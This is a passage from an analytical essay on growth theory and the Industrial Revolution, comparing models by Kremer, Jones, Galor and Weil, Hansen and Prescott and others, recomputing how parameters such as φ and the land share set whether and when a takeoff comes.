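Both models with schooling have to account for the timing of events in England, where the Industrial Revolution conventionally starts around 1760 or 1770. Galor (2004), in *From Stagnation to Growth*, reports that literacy was largely unchanged from 1750 to 1830, and that the average schooling of male workers did not rise significantly until the 1830s, then tripled by the early twentieth century. School enrolment among ten-year-olds rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Births per woman fell from about 5 in 1875 to nearly 2 in 1925.

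The delay between the first factories and the change in families was therefore about a century. O'Rourke, Rahman and Taylor (2007), in *Trade, Knowledge, and the Industrial Revolution*, argue that it reveals a mistake about technology itself. The new textile machines let employers replace skilled craftsmen with unskilled workers, women and children, which is why the Luddites broke them. If faster change had made skill more valuable, skilled wages should have pulled ahead. Instead, the extra pay of building craftsmen over labourers fell from above 60% in the early eighteenth century to below 50% by the 1810s. (Craftsmen learned through apprenticeship, so this is only an indirect measure of what schooling was worth.)

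In their alternative model, inventors design machines for whichever kind of labour is plentiful. Unskilled workers were plentiful in 1770, so early machines used them, which encouraged large families. Scientific knowledge and cheaper international trade later made it profitable to invent for skilled workers, and births fell only after that. Their simulations follow the British record well until the mass education reforms of the late nineteenth century. That exception also matters for Galor and Weil's model, because it suggests that governments, not just parents weighing returns, put children in school.

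English schooling even declined for a time. de Pleijt (2018), in *Human capital formation in the long run*, found large gains in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, then a strong decline in average years of education after about 1720. In *Human Capital Formation during the First Industrial Revolution*, de Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf found that English localities with more steam engines had more highly skilled mechanics and fewer unskilled workers, but no higher literacy or school enrolment. New technology there raised the demand for skill, as Schultz's argument requires, but not for the kind that schools taught.

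Galor accepts the dates but replies that production made only limited use of education in the first phase of industrialisation. In the second phase, industry needed educated workers, and schooling spread and births fell within the same few decades. On this reading, the long delay is the Post-Malthusian regime, in which population growth should still be rising.

The reply works for the fall in births, which did coincide with mass schooling, but less well for the start of growth. In the 2000 model, population pushes progress up to the threshold, and education then causes the sharp acceleration. If English education stagnated until the 1830s, something else must explain the first 70 years. Population could, and Lagerlöf's numbers allow for this, since technology in them grows faster than population well before schooling begins. In that case, Kremer's mechanism explains the start of the takeoff,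 and education explains why it continued and why families became smaller. Lower mortality, Bar and Leukhina's explanation, could instead account for the smaller families.

Recent evidence strengthens the case that schooling mattered earlier. In a working paper, de Pleijt had concluded that human capital "had no role to play during the Industrial Revolution itself". But in *Education and Skills during the First Industrial Revolution in England*, de Pleijt, Koschnick and Wallis (2026) find that new schools made it easier for boys to enter apprenticeships in highly skilled trades. This would mean that schooling contributed to the first decades of industrial growth through a fairly small group of craftsmen, but it would not have given most parents a reason to have fewer children.

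## The case that chance and local conditions decided it

If a fairly small group of craftsmen made the first decades of industrial growth possible, that growth might not have happened had a few events gone differently. Broadberry (2007) writes in *Recent Developments In The Theory Of Very Long Run Growth* that growth theorists are often content to treat an industrial revolution as inevitable, with the details of a model affecting only its timing. Many economic historians give chance a larger part and think events could easily have gone another way.

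The two sides often mean different things by "inevitable". It can mean that a takeoff had to come eventually, that it had to come roughly when it did, or that it had to start in England. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false. Kremer's and Jones's models support only the first, since the dates they produce depend on parameters chosen to fit the historical record and both models treat the world as one economy.

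### Did England have to be first?

In 1977 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts argued, in Broadberry's summary, that Britain's being first does not show that it had been the country most likely to be first. Crafts later objected to models in which a larger population produces more ideas, because bigger countries had not grown faster.

Mokyr and Voth add evidence on the second point. China's population rose from 130 million in 1650 to 420 million in 1850 without an Industrial Revolution, while Britain's had barely grown in the half century before 1750. Before Britain took the lead, Europe's most successful economies tended to be city states.

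These facts rule out population size as the reason England was first. They are much weaker evidence against Kremer's model or Galor and Weil's, which apply to the world as a whole. Mokyr and Voth concede that differences between countries are poor evidence against such models.

The economist Justin Lin argued that a large population is an advantage when inventions come from everyday work, because more farmers and craftsmen make more chance discoveries. In his view, the advantage disappears once progress depends on experiment and theory. This would explain why China was inventive under the Song dynasty (960–1279) and fell behind later. If Lin is right, the assumption in Kremer's world model that everyone looks for ideas became less accurate just as growth was about to accelerate.

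Broadberry thinks Crafts's question should now be why Britain was ahead of Holland, since later research found that wages in eighteenth-century France were low. High wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing. Holland had high wages but too small a market to reward inventors, and France had a large market but low wages. British cotton producers also benefited from imports from India, which had made cotton cloth popular, and from protective laws between 1701 and 1774, which gave them a home market while they could not yet compete with Indian goods abroad. This account relies on local conditions more than on luck, but it implies that the takeoff could have started later or elsewhere if those conditions had been different.

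### Harvests, marriages and machines

Voigtländer and Voth (2006), in *Why England?*, used a simulation to estimate how much chance could have changed the outcome. Their model economy has farming and manufacturing sectors, and the weather makes farm output vary at random. They based the size of these shocks on English real wages between 1600 and 1780. On average, 60% of a good or bad year's effect carries over into the next year.

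A good harvest can have lasting effects in the model. People buy a minimum amount of food first, so as they get richer they spend a larger share of their income on manufactured goods. They also invest more, which adds new kinds of machines, and the greater variety makes production more efficient. In manufacturing, 1% more capital raises productivity by about 0.44%. Bad harvests have the opposite effect, and on balance the shocks slow growth.

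How much a country gains from good harvests depends on how its population responds. In England, couples married later when incomes fell, so they had fewer children. This slowed population growth and kept incomes well above subsistence, which left people money for manufactured goods. Voigtländer and Voth assumed a constant birth rate of 4% a year for China, with hunger as the only check on population.

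The model was run 1,000 times for the period from 1700 to 1850. At the start, manufacturing employed 23% of workers outside services in England, 16% in France and 11% in China. The English results varied widely, and England's actual performance was in the better half. France's manufacturing share averaged 36.5% by 1850, and France had a less than 25% chance of industrialising faster than Britain. China's best run was markedly worse than any English run.

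Voigtländer and Voth then changed England's conditions one at a time. The table gives the median of 1,000 runs for each case.

| England with | Income growth (% a year) | Population growth (% a year) | Workers in manufacturing in 1850 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own conditions | 0.34 | 0.57 | 49 |
| Chinese birth pattern | −0.15 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Chinese starting levels | 0.13 | −0.08 | 28 |
| No support for the poor | 0.33 | 0.56 | 48 |

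The birth pattern makes the largest difference, but this result depends on a narrow margin. In runs without weather shocks, an economy that started where England did could keep growing if its population grew by no more than 3.7% a year. The Chinese birth rate of 4% is just above that limit, and Voigtländer and Voth based it on fertility shortly before China's demographic transition, long after 1700.

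The figure for France also covers only one kind of luck. The model leaves out lucky inventions, wars and political accidents, so France's real chance could have been higher. The link between capital and productivity comes from only four periods of English growth between 1700 and 1860, and Voigtländer and Voth admit that productivity growth may have caused investment rather than the other way round.

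Voigtländer and Voth's results are evidence against the claim that England had to industrialise first. In their model, the pace of industrialisation also depends partly on luck. The results do not test whether a takeoff had to come eventually, because the simulations end in 1850 and Voigtländer and Voth deliberately gave larger populations no advantage in producing technology.

### Growth that could have petered out

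The economic historian Joel Mokyr questions the more basic assumption that a burst of invention must lead to lasting growth. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes propositional knowledge, about how nature works, from prescriptive knowledge, the techniques for making or doing things. People who discover a technique without knowing why it works find it hard to improve or adapt. Earlier waves of invention, including those that produced mechanical clocks and cast iron, faded for this reason. In the eighteenth century, scientists and craftsmen began to learn from each other, and advances in each kind of knowledge made the other more productive.

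Waterwheels show how this could happen even when the science was poor. Theorists' first predictions about wheels were usually wrong, but they gave engineers such as John Smeaton specific questions to test with models and measurements. Their results then improved the theory of moving water. The new designs captured 60–80% of the water's energy, up from about 30–40% for traditional wheels.

Mokyr and Voth accept that the early Industrial Revolution needed little science. They note that the textile machines required not much more than Archimedes knew. But they find it hard to believe that growth would have continued and spread across Europe without a growing body of knowledge for inventors to draw on. Without it, England could have had its spinning machines and then stagnated again. In the idea production function, this would mean that φ varies. It would fall as people ran out of easy improvements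 to techniques they did not understand, and rise when theory opened up new ones.

Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, tested Mokyr's argument on English texts from 1600 to 1800. The main source was a catalogue of nearly 286,000 printed titles. Title pages of the time often summarised the book, and averaged about 55 words. Koschnick classed physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopedias as theoretical, and technical manuals, navigation, scientific instruments and patents as practical. This gave about 11,000 texts, which Koschnick analysed in four steps:

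1. A language model trained mostly on old texts turned each title into a list of numbers, so that titles with similar meanings had similar numbers.
2. A title counted as innovative if it resembled titles from the next 20 years in its field more than it resembled earlier ones.
3. A practical title counted as drawing on theory if it was closer to recent theoretical titles than similar practical titles before it had been. The same measure worked in the other direction.
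4. Koschnick then checked whether titles that drew more on the other kind of knowledge were more innovative, allowing for differences between fields and years.

Before 1720, practical titles that drew on theory were less innovative than other practical titles. Bad theory could do harm. For example, the belief that nature abhors a vacuum implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height, but pumps failed above about 10 metres. The relationship became positive by 1740–1759, and in 1760–1779 a practical title that drew twice as much on theory was 10.6% more innovative. Among theoretical titles, drawing on practice had no relationship with innovation before 1740, but in 1760–1779 a title that drew twice as much on practice was 8.3% more innovative.

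A general change in writing style might have produced the same pattern, so Koschnick ran placebo tests with subjects that should not have helped inventors, such as poetry, drama and travel. None showed a similar rise. None of the 44 other subjects in the catalogue had as strong a link in 1760–1779. Only medicine did in 1740–1759, and it could reasonably count as theoretical knowledge. Koschnick also had a language model rewrite the titles in a simpler style. This replaced more than half of the words, but the positive links in the later eighteenth century remained.

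The timing matches Mokyr's account well, and the placebo tests make style an unlikely explanation. But the measure of innovation is noisy, and its correlation with citations of eighteenth-century patents is only 0.02. Koschnick treats the results as associations, not proof that theory made particular inventions better. Among patents, the link appears only in 1760–1779, and it is not significant for textiles, which is consistent with Mokyr and Voth's remark about Archimedes.

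A larger gap is that the results stop around 1780, because the measure needs 20 years of later titles, while Mokyr's main claim is about why growth continued in the nineteenth century. The texts also come almost entirely from England, so they cannot show whether France or Holland was going through the same change.

### Certain by assumption

Mokyr and Voth criticise Hansen and Prescott's model because its assumptions make the Industrial Revolution inevitable. This result follows from the growth rate the modellers chose for a technology that nobody yet uses, so it is not a historical finding. Mokyr and Voth also point out that farming and industry both became more productive when growth accelerated, by some measures at similar rates.

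This criticism applies less to Kremer, whose certainty depends on the feedback condition, which evidence could contradict.

In other models, an economy can stay poor forever. *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (Aoki, 2022) formalises the historian Kenneth Pomeranz's argument that Britain escaped a land shortage that still held China back. Coal replaced timber, and the Americas supplied cotton, sugar and wood that would otherwise have needed European land.

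In Aoki's model, households spend first on food, then on raising children, and on manufactured goods for themselves only when they are richer still. In the Malthusian state everyone farms, and farmers make tools and other goods in their spare time. Aoki assumes that this home production never improves, because farmers do not share their methods and easily lose them. Farming does improve, but population growth absorbs the gains.

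A large enough increase in land from outside the model changes this. Food takes less labour, households have income left after raising children, and some people start to work full time in manufacturing. Manufacturing productivity begins to grow only after they do, and it keeps growing if population does not rise too fast. Epidemics and wars have a similar effect, because they leave more land for each survivor, but Aoki finds that they mattered less than coal and the Americas.

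Population therefore has the opposite effect in Aoki's model to the one it has in Kremer's. A smaller population makes escape easier because it leaves more land per person, and a larger one brings no extra ideas. Without an outside increase in land, an economy in the Malthusian steady state would stay there, so the model contradicts even the claim that a takeoff had to come eventually.

That conclusion depends on treating the extra land as an outside event. Britain had coal underground long before it industrialised, but using much of it required better mines and pumps, and reaching the Americas required ships and navigation. If these came from a growing stock of ideas, the extra land was partly a result of the feedback that Aoki leaves out. The historical comparison is also in dispute. Broadberry reports that labourers' wages in the Yangzi delta, China's richest region, bought 87% as much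 grain as English wages in 1550–1649, but only 38% as much in 1750–1849. If China was falling behind before British industry grew, land was probably not the only important difference.

By contrast, a larger supply of wood delayed industrialisation in Pezzey, Stern and Lu's coal model. Plentiful resources can therefore help or hinder a takeoff, depending on whether the modeller assumes that inventors respond to spare income or to scarcity.

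### A certain takeoff at an accidental time and place

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, argue that the takeoff was certain but that its place and date were largely accidental. They describe invention as tinkering, in which people modify a good or combine several existing ones. An aeroplane, for example, combines a glider with an internal combustion engine. If M is the number of different goods, then

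new goods per period = P × (α₁M + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × triples + α₄ × sets of four)

P and the α's set the chance that an attempt to combine goods produces something worth having, and that chance is no higher for larger combinations. Growth still speeds up because the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of goods. Fifty goods can form 1,225 pairs and 230,300 sets of four, while a hundred can form 4,950 pairs and 3.9 million sets of four. Change is therefore slow for a long period and then explosive, even though P stays constant.

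Koppl and colleagues also consider rulers and others who seize what people make. They retell a Roman story in which a craftsman showed the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass, and the emperor had him killed to keep the invention from making gold worthless. In the model, such behaviour lowers P and delays the takeoff but does not prevent it, because any P above zero is enough.

Koppl and colleagues' model does not support all of their conclusions. Its equation has no random draws and covers only one economy, so the claim that the Industrial Revolution's place and date were accidental is their interpretation. They chose the parameters to fit world output from AD 1 to 2015. They also count only the net increase in goods, which leaves out the possibility that people lose techniques faster than they find new ones.

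The model also fits twentieth-century evidence poorly. Population has no effect on invention in this model, and once there are many goods, the number of new ones rises roughly with the fourth power of M. This is equivalent to an idea production function with λ = 0 and φ = 4, which Kremer rejected because technology did not accelerate nearly enough after the Second World War. Combining old ideas may explain part of the acceleration, but the share of combinations that prove useful must have fallen over time.

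### When a local failure is only a delay

Defenders of the feedback between population and ideas can accept much of the case for chance. They can argue that if England had failed to take off, its inventions would still have been available to people elsewhere, and the world's population would have kept adding to them. France, Holland or some other place would then have taken off later. Voigtländer and Voth accept that, for the world as a whole, a larger population speeds up technological change.

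The reply works only if the chance of a takeoff does not shrink after each failure. Suppose the chance that some region takes off is 10% in every century. The chance that none has taken off is then 35% after ten centuries and 0.5% after fifty. If a growing stock of ideas raises the chance of a takeoff, the wait is shorter. But if that chance starts at 10% and halves each century, the chance that a takeoff ever happens is only about 19%.

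Even a successful reply doesn't settle when the Industrial Revolution would happen. In Jones's simulation, removing the twentieth-century rise in rewards for inventors delays it by 300 years. Roodman later added random shocks to the growth equation itself, so chance can affect the timing.

For the odds to hold up, people must keep most of what they learn. A small change to Kremer's simple model shows why. If people lose a fraction d of their ideas each year, then

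growth rate of A = δN − d

Technology improves only if the population N is above d/δ. A smaller population loses ideas faster than it finds them. It can then support fewer people, who find even fewer ideas, so the decline does not reverse with time.

Whether a population is large enough depends on how far ideas travel. Suppose the threshold is 4 million people. Four isolated societies of 2 million each would all decline, but if they shared everything they learned, they would count as one society of 8 million and would advance. The reply therefore cannot use the world total for every period. Even within eighteenth-century England, ideas could be hard to find. Koschnick notes that patent descriptions were scattered among three offices and that reading one required knowing the patentee's name.

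Printing and trade reduced both problems over time, so the reply is more convincing for 1750 than for 10,000 BC. By 1750, techniques were in print in several countries, and one country's failure would probably not have destroyed them. Mokyr's objection remains, because keeping and sharing techniques may not be enough if people need theory to improve them. A larger population might also have produced more theorists and eventually brought them together with craftsmen. But in China, even several hundred million people did not guarantee this within two centuries.

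## What sets the date of the takeoff, and what decides whether it comes

In these models, whether a failed takeoff means a delay or lasting poverty depends on a few parameters. Some affect only the date of the takeoff, while others determine whether growth accelerates at all. The modellers published the parameter values, but the calculations below are new.

### Kremer's line from different starting dates

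Kremer fitted a straight line relating the growth rate of world population to its size over a million years. The slope is 0.524, so each extra billion people adds 0.524 percentage points to the yearly growth rate. If population followed such a line, it would become infinite after 1/(cN₀) years, where c is 0.00524 and N₀ is the starting population in billions. If the line described history exactly, every starting date would give the same date for infinite population. The last column of the table gives the slope that would produce the change in population between each row and the next.

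| Start | Population (millions) | Population becomes infinite | Slope that fits the years to the next start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | about AD 527,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | about AD 37,700 | 2.4 |
| AD 1 | 170 | about 1120 | 0.24 |
| 1500 | 425 | about 1950 | 0.43 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | about 2017 | 0.48 (to 1990) |

The takeoff would come about 50 years before each of these dates, when population growth on the line reaches about 2% a year, the real-world maximum.

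The final date moves from AD 527,000 to 1120 because early populations grew much faster for their size than the line implies. Between 10,000 BC and AD 1, the slope was almost five times Kremer's. Over the next fifteen centuries it was less than half Kremer's, so the final date moves later again. A single constant δ cannot produce the growth seen in both periods.

These misses barely affect the regression because it measures errors in percentage points. For 10,000 BC, the line predicts growth of 0.002% a year, while the actual figure was 0.0045%. That gap is tiny compared with the errors for modern decades, but it changes the final date by tens of thousands of years.

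Kremer's estimate of the line's constant, the growth rate at zero population, has the same problem. It is −0.002% a year with a standard error of 0.036%, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But that standard error is far larger than the growth rate of population in 1,000,000 BC, which was only 0.0003% a year. With the constant exactly as estimated, the 125,000 people alive then would have died out. With a constant one standard error higher, the population would have become infinite within about 19,000 years. Kremer also ran a version that gives long periods more weight, which cuts the standard error to 0.001%, still about four times the growth rate in 1,000,000 BC.

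A forecaster living in the past could not have found the date either. Someone in AD 1 who used the slope of the previous ten thousand years would have expected infinite population around AD 240, and someone in 1500 who used the slope since AD 1 would have expected it around 2500. The line gives a date near the present only because Kremer fitted it to data that include the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

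The wait is inversely proportional to both the starting population and the slope, so an error of 1% in either one moves the date by 1% of the wait. That is about 10,000 years for a model that starts in 1,000,000 BC and ends near the present. Kremer notes that some estimates put the population in 10,000 BC at 10 million rather than 4 million. The slope needed to reach the population of the year 1500 is 0.85 starting from 10 million and 2.15 starting from 4 million.

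Kremer's model explains why growth should speed up, but it cannot predict the date of the Industrial Revolution, and Kremer did not claim that it could.

### What a good century for inventors is worth

Jones's model adds the innovation share, π, which can change over time. If population adjusts at once to what technology can support, the effect of π on the date has a simple form. New ideas per year are δ(πN)^λ A^φ. Replacing N with the population that A supports at resting income gives

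new ideas per year = π^λ × F(A), where F(A) = δ ȳ^(−λ/(1−β)) × A^(φ + λ/(1−β))

F(A) depends only on the stock of ideas, A. Dividing both sides by F(A) and summing over the years shows that the yearly values of π^λ must add up to a fixed total for A to move from one level to another. The order of good and bad years makes no difference.

With Jones's λ of 3/4, doubling π multiplies a year's contribution by 2^0.75, or 1.68. A century at double the usual π therefore counts as 168 ordinary years and brings the takeoff forward by 68 years. The effect is the same whether the century falls in the Bronze Age or just before the Industrial Revolution.

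Jones, however, remarked that reforms in favour of inventors bring greater benefits when the takeoff is near. Both statements are right. The reform moves the whole path forward by 68 years whether it comes early or late, but a 68-year lead makes little difference when hardly anything is changing. At the growth rate Kremer gives for 25,000 to 10,000 BC, it means 0.2% more people and no lasting gain in income. At the rate just after 1800, it means 48% more people, and sustained growth in income is close enough for the reformers' grandchildren to benefit.

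The figure of 68 years also assumes that π is otherwise constant. In Jones's series, π rises from around 0.003% of output in prehistory to about 0.4% in the nineteenth century. Doubling the prehistoric share for a century would have added fewer ideas than inventors at the nineteenth-century share could produce in two years. When π rises this way, the same proportional increase moves the date more if it comes near the takeoff than if it comes long before.

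If people forget ideas, the comparison can go the other way. Suppose an early society finds new ideas only 10% faster than it loses old ones. Doubling π raises the flow of discoveries by 68% but leaves losses unchanged, so net progress is 8.5 times as fast. A century of this brings the takeoff forward by about 750 years, compared with 68 years if nothing is forgotten. Once discoveries far outnumber losses, the gain falls to about 68 years. Institutions that helped people to find and keep techniques could therefore have mattered most in societies that were losing ideas almost as fast as they found them.

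The accumulation rule also gives a rough check on Jones's counterfactual, in which π stays at its nineteenth-century value instead of rising twelvefold. Each twentieth-century year at the higher value counts as 6.4 years at the lower one, so removing the increase delays the takeoff by up to about 545 years, depending on how much of the century comes before the takeoff. Jones's figure of more than 300 years is within that range. The check is only rough because population was no longer absorbing every gain by the twentieth century.

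### A late start for the second technology

In Hansen and Prescott's model, the takeoff comes when the productivity of factories passes a threshold that is constant in the long run. The starting level of that productivity, its growth rate and the height of the threshold settle the date. Factory productivity grows by 51.8% every 35 years, so halving its starting level delays adoption by

35 × ln 2 / ln 1.518 = 58 years

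If population grows at a steady percentage rate, halving the starting population delays the takeoff by the time the population takes to double, however long the wait already was. In Kremer's model, halving the starting population doubles the wait, because a smaller population also grows more slowly.

A policy that left factories only 1% as productive as they could be would delay adoption by 386 years at the same growth rate. A fixed barrier can only delay the takeoff. To prevent it, the barrier would have to keep worsening as fast as the technology improved.

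These delays are short only because the unused technology in the model grows at a rate taken from rich countries after the Second World War. The table shows how much longer the delays are at slower rates used elsewhere in the models.

| Growth of factory productivity | Where the rate comes from | Delay if the starting level is halved (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 51.8% per 35 years | Hansen and Prescott, factories | 58 |
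| 10% per 25 years | Hansen and colleagues, factories from 1745 to 1870 | 182 |
| 3.2% per 35 years | Hansen and Prescott, farms | 770 |
| 0.025% a year | Bar and Leukhina, outside farming around 1600 | 2,800 |

The growth of factory productivity before 1745 has a large effect on the date of the Industrial Revolution. Hansen and colleagues write that this productivity was perhaps growing slowly, but that the growth had no effect on their results because firms were not using the technology. Yet at the slowest rate in the table, a modest difference in what people knew in antiquity would move the date by thousands of years.

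The two kinds of model also differ in how much resting income matters. In the version of the factory model without capital, the threshold is β times resting income. A resting income 10% higher, perhaps because couples marry later, raises the threshold by 10% and delays adoption by eight years at Hansen and Prescott's growth rate. In Kremer's simple model with β = 2/3, a given level of technology then supports 25% fewer people, so the remaining wait is a third longer. Neither model includes the benefit Voigtländer and Voth found in higher incomes, that people spend more on manufactured goods.

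### When the feedback fails

None of these changes can stop a takeoff in a model where people keep their ideas and the feedback condition, λ > (1−β)(1−φ), holds. The condition does not depend on δ or π.

With λ = 3/4 and a land share of one third, the condition for a takeoff fails if φ is below −1.25. Jones's value of 1/2 is well above that threshold, but modern research data point to a much lower φ.

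*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. In its 2017 working-paper version, this falls by 5.3% a year for the American economy as a whole between 1930 and 2015. At that rate it halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

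TFP grew by about 1.5% a year. Dividing the fall in research productivity by the growth of technology gives 1−φ, which is 3.4 in the working paper if λ is 1. (The paper's symbol for this number is β, which means something else in the growth models.) The φ of −2.1 that Roodman took from the same research gives 1−φ = 3.1. The table gives the resulting exponent on population, and growth accelerates if that exponent is above zero.

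| Land share | Exponent if 1−φ = 3.1 | Exponent if 1−φ = 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| 1/4 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

With either estimate, the feedback holds at a land share of one quarter but narrowly fails at one third, and the modellers use values across that range. Hansen and Prescott chose shares for labour and capital and gave land the remaining 0.3, and they say they lacked good data on shares in the earlier period. Whether the world had to escape poverty thus depends on a difference in the land share that nobody can measure for prehistory.

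Setting λ to 1 matters less than one might expect. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower, but the same data then imply a proportionally lower 1−φ. As long as growth is roughly steady, modern data determine only the ratio of the two, and dividing the feedback condition by 1−φ shows that it needs nothing else:

λ / (1−φ) > 1−β

This ratio is 2 with Kremer's values, 1.5 with Jones's and about 0.3 with those of Bloom and colleagues. The highest and lowest values differ largely because they compare TFP growth with different things. Kremer compared TFP growth of 2% a year with population growth of 1%. Bloom and colleagues compared TFP growth with the growth of research effort, which rose several times as fast as population because a larger share of people and money went into research. Kremer's method attributes the results of that shift to population, so it probably overstates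 the feedback.

Even where the condition holds, a model with weak feedback doesn't fit the historical record. World population rose 225-fold between 10,000 BC and 1800. With an exponent of 0.15, this increase would have raised the population growth rate 2.3-fold, but the actual rate rose about 130-fold. With the same exponent and the growth rate of AD 1 as a starting point, population would take about 12,000 years to become infinite. A takeoff that is certain in the model could therefore come far too late to explain the eighteenth century.

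### Do modern estimates apply to ancient invention?

The American figure averages very different fields. The working paper gives separate values of 1−φ for several of them, with two calculations for each crop. With λ set to 1, each value implies a maximum land share at which the feedback would accelerate growth if all invention were like that field.

| Field | 1−φ | Highest land share |
|---|---|---|
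| Computer chips | 0.2 | Any |
| Cotton | −0.9 or 2.5 | Any, or 40% |
| Soybeans | 3.8 or 6.3 | 26% or 16% |
| Wheat | 3.7 or 6.8 | 27% or 15% |
| Corn | 4.5 or 7.2 | 22% or 14% |
| Listed firms, by four measures | 0.9 to 1.8 | 56% or more |
| Whole economy | 3.4 | 29% |

Most of the crop values are worse for the feedback than the national average, but they measure decline within one line of research, which is a poor guide to φ for the whole economy when improvement can come from a new direction. One could argue that crops are still the best guide to the past, because food limits population in a Malthusian economy. But modern breeders work on plants that farmers had already been improving for thousands of years. The first farmers had wild plants, and they could also raise output by digging canals, making ploughs or bringing in crops from elsewhere.

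Research may also become easier before it becomes harder. Bloom and colleagues found that productivity in two areas of cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s and later fell. If fields commonly start this way, φ would have been higher when most fields were new.

Some of the modern decline may have nothing to do with discovery. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted to defensive research, which protects their market position and had no counterpart among Neolithic farmers. *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a study of patenting by all US firms over 45 years. The study found that patents per unit of research input were rising, and that there was a fairly steady link between the growth of a firm's patents and its labour productivity. These findings suggest that the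 national figure mixes the difficulty of finding ideas with other reasons for slow growth, but they don't give an alternative value of φ, because a patent is not a fixed amount of A.

Researchers also disagree about what it means for ideas to get harder to find. The OECD has published a simplified example in which constant research effort adds the same absolute amount to crop yields each year, so percentage growth falls from 1.5% to 1%. By the method of Bloom and colleagues, this is a decline in research productivity, but other researchers reject this because each year's effort still adds as much as before. The dispute doesn't affect the feedback between population and ideas. Constant absolute gains mean that φ is 0, and if λ is 1, population growth then accelerates at any land share below 1.

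One reason to apply the modern estimate to the past is that the usual explanation for a low φ, that people make the easy discoveries first, holds in any age. The best argument against doing so is that population growth accelerated. If φ had been around −2.4 since prehistory and the land share had been one third, the loop would have slowed growth, and something else would have had to overcome that drag and produce the whole acceleration. A rising π or δ could have done so, but only by rising far more than in Jones's simulation, which is already hard to believe in places. More likely, φ was higher in the past. Still, the modern figures show that the feedback condition is an empirical claim that could be false, and that it may be close to failing now.

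A takeoff could still happen if the condition failed. A large enough rise in π could push incomes past the level at which families get smaller, and people would then keep most of the gains. But this takeoff would depend on the change in institutions, and the percentage growth rate would fade unless research effort kept rising.

### Which parameters matter most

The table compares changes to a shared baseline, which uses Jones's exponents and sets δ so that population would become infinite 12,000 years after 10,000 BC. Changing δ or π alters the initial growth rate, while the rows for φ, λ and the land share keep that rate fixed and change only how strongly growth accelerates.

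| Change | New wait (years) | Can this parameter prevent a takeoff? |
|---|---|---|
| φ falls from 1/2 to −1 | 84,000 | Yes, at −1.25 or below |
| δ halves | 24,000 | Only if people lose ideas |
| λ falls from 3/4 to 1/2 | 21,000 | Yes, at 1/6 or below |
| π halves permanently | 20,200 | Only if people lose ideas |
| Land share rises from 1/3 to 1/2 | 14,000 | Not while φ is 1/2 |
| π doubles for one century | 11,932 | No |

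The date depends most on φ, because the published values run from 1/2, which gives a wait of 12,000 years, to below −2, where the takeoff never comes. δ is second, because the wait is inversely proportional to it and nobody has measured it independently. λ and a permanent change in π have effects of similar size for the changes in the table. The land share matters less, and a single good or bad century hardly matters over such a long wait.

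φ also matters most for whether a takeoff comes, but the land share moves up to second. The land share makes little difference at Jones's value of φ, but it decides the outcome at the modern American value. λ ranks third because, at Jones's φ, the condition for a takeoff fails only if researchers duplicate nearly all of each other's work. δ and π affect whether a takeoff comes only when people forget ideas.

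In Hansen and Prescott's model, the growth rate of the second technology before anyone uses it matters most for both whether the takeoff comes and when. If that rate is zero and the technology starts below the threshold, the takeoff never comes. If the rate is above zero, it determines how long the takeoff takes to arrive. This parameter also has the least evidence behind it, because an unused technology leaves no record of output.

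## How well the historical data support the feedback

Nobody can measure φ, λ or the land share for prehistory, so the main evidence for the feedback is the population record. The feedback implies that population grew faster when it was larger. Kremer tested this with regressions, which find the straight line closest to a set of points.

### A line through 37 points

Each point is a period between two dates in the population record, and the line relates population growth during the period to population at its start. The line's slope is 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026 (a measure of how far chance might have moved the estimate). Population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates (the R²). If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, the slope should be near zero, but it is about 20 standard errors above zero.

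Kremer repeated the regression on parts of the data and with different weights.

| Data | Periods | Slope | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000,000 BC | 37 | 0.524 | 0.026 | 0.92 |
| From 1,000,000 BC, long periods count more | 37 | 0.504 | 0.037 | 0.62 |
| From 200 BC | 27 | 0.537 | 0.033 | 0.91 |
| From 200 BC, long periods count more | 27 | 0.548 | 0.038 | 0.79 |
| From 200 BC, periods of about 200 years | 11 | 1.11 | 0.155 | 0.85 |

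The last slope is about twice the others because population and its growth rate both rise during a 200-year period, which makes average growth higher than you would expect from the population at the start. Population estimates by three other authors give slopes between 0.50 and 0.82, and separate regressions for Europe, China and India also give positive slopes.

The R² of 0.92 depends mostly on the eight periods since 1900, which supply about three quarters of the variation in population from which the first regression estimates its slope. The same regression on only the 24 periods up to 1700 gives a slope of 0.18, with a standard error of 0.09, and an R² of 0.15. The relationship is positive but weak in the centuries before 1700, which are the ones that matter for explaining the Industrial Revolution.

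Kremer found something similar by ending the data at successive dates. In the unweighted regression, population stops being a significant predictor when the data end during the decline of the Roman Empire, and again when they end after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. When longer periods are given more weight, population is significant for every end date after 4000 BC. This weighting is reasonable because plagues and wars average out over long periods, but it also gives more influence to the oldest figures.

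A good fit would not show that population caused the acceleration, because any other variable that accelerated in the same way would fit equally well. The calendar year by itself explains almost nothing, because it rises steadily, but Kremer admits that an exponential function of the year can replace population in the regression. Few obvious economic variables grew like that.

To test causation more directly, Kremer compared societies that lost contact when the seas rose after the last ice age. By 1500, the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, and so presumably by population at the time of separation. The people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The order of the four inhabited regions would arise by chance one time in 24. However, the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and the model predicts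 only about a sixth of the Americas' actual population density.

### When the early figures are guesses

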